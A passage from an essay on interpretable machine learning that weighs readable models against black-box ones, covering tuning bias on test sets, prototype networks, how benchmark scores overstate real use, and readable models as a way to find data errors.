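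Part of the variation comes from how researchers use the test photographs. The original studies of these networks split the photographs evenly between training and test sets and kept no third set for choosing settings. Choosing settings by their test results makes the reported accuracy too high. If a designer tries 50 settings that all have a true accuracy of 78 per cent, and chance independently moves each result by about half a point, the best one will score about 79.

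Schlinge and colleagues avoided this by setting aside 30 per cent of the photographs and tuning only on the rest. But a bias of about one point can't explain a difference of 14 points. They also changed the training procedure and the ways of varying the training images, and used a coarser grid for PIP-Net than its designers had. They expected these changes to lower accuracy, so their figures shouldn't be read as the true loss from the constraints either.

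In the same study, DAPL was more than five percentage points more accurate than ProtoPNet. Penalising DAPL's prototypes for responding to the background made them match the parts of the bird better and left accuracy almost unchanged. However, the penalty requires an outline of the bird in each training photograph, which adds work to preparing the data.

### What benchmark accuracy leaves out

Readable models can take more time and effort to build. Billa and colleagues found that methods which explicitly search for sparse models take much longer to train. In language models, the main drawback of sparse weights is the extra computation they require. Experts may also have to mark images or check curves.

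A benchmark score can also overstate how well a model would work in use. Test data usually come from the same source as the training data, which is why networks that relied on compression marks looked accurate until the marks were gone. Rudin and colleagues also describe a model for selecting embryos in fertility treatment whose reported AUC was too high because the test included many obvious cases. Suppose half of the embryos that fail look hopeless to anyone, and a model ranks those last but orders the rest at random. Its AUC is still 0.75, although it doesn't help with the choices a clinic finds difficult.

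Accuracy doesn't measure the quality of the explanations. Students preferred ProtoSSL's example heartbeats to those of a more accurate network, and participants in HIVE would have given up several percentage points of accuracy to keep an explanation.

### Finding errors in the data

The most important objection to the benchmarks is that they hold the data fixed. In a real project, people can read an interpretable model, notice something wrong, correct the data and train again. Rudin and colleagues argue that interpretability therefore often increases accuracy.

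Rudin's example is a project, begun in 2007, to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes. The data included dispatchers' typed notes and records of cables dating from the 1880s. Complex methods predicted no better than logistic regression, but power engineers could understand the simpler model, and their comments helped the team correct the data and redefine the problem. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia data is similar.

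Neither project had a second team working on the same data with a black box and post-hoc tools, so they don't show how much of the improvement was due to the readable model. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues offer broader but informal support, reporting that in their experience users are rarely satisfied with the first interpretable model because they see flaws they can fix. The apartment experiments give mixed evidence. The researchers found the flaw by reading the weights, but participants who saw the weights were worse at correcting the bad price.

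Even if readable models are the best way to find errors, the final model doesn't have to be readable. A team could use an additive model to find a miscoded heart rate, correct the column and then train a foundation model on the corrected table. The corrections would improve both models, and the difference in accuracy between them might remain. But the team could not spot new errors in the same way once the foundation model was in use.
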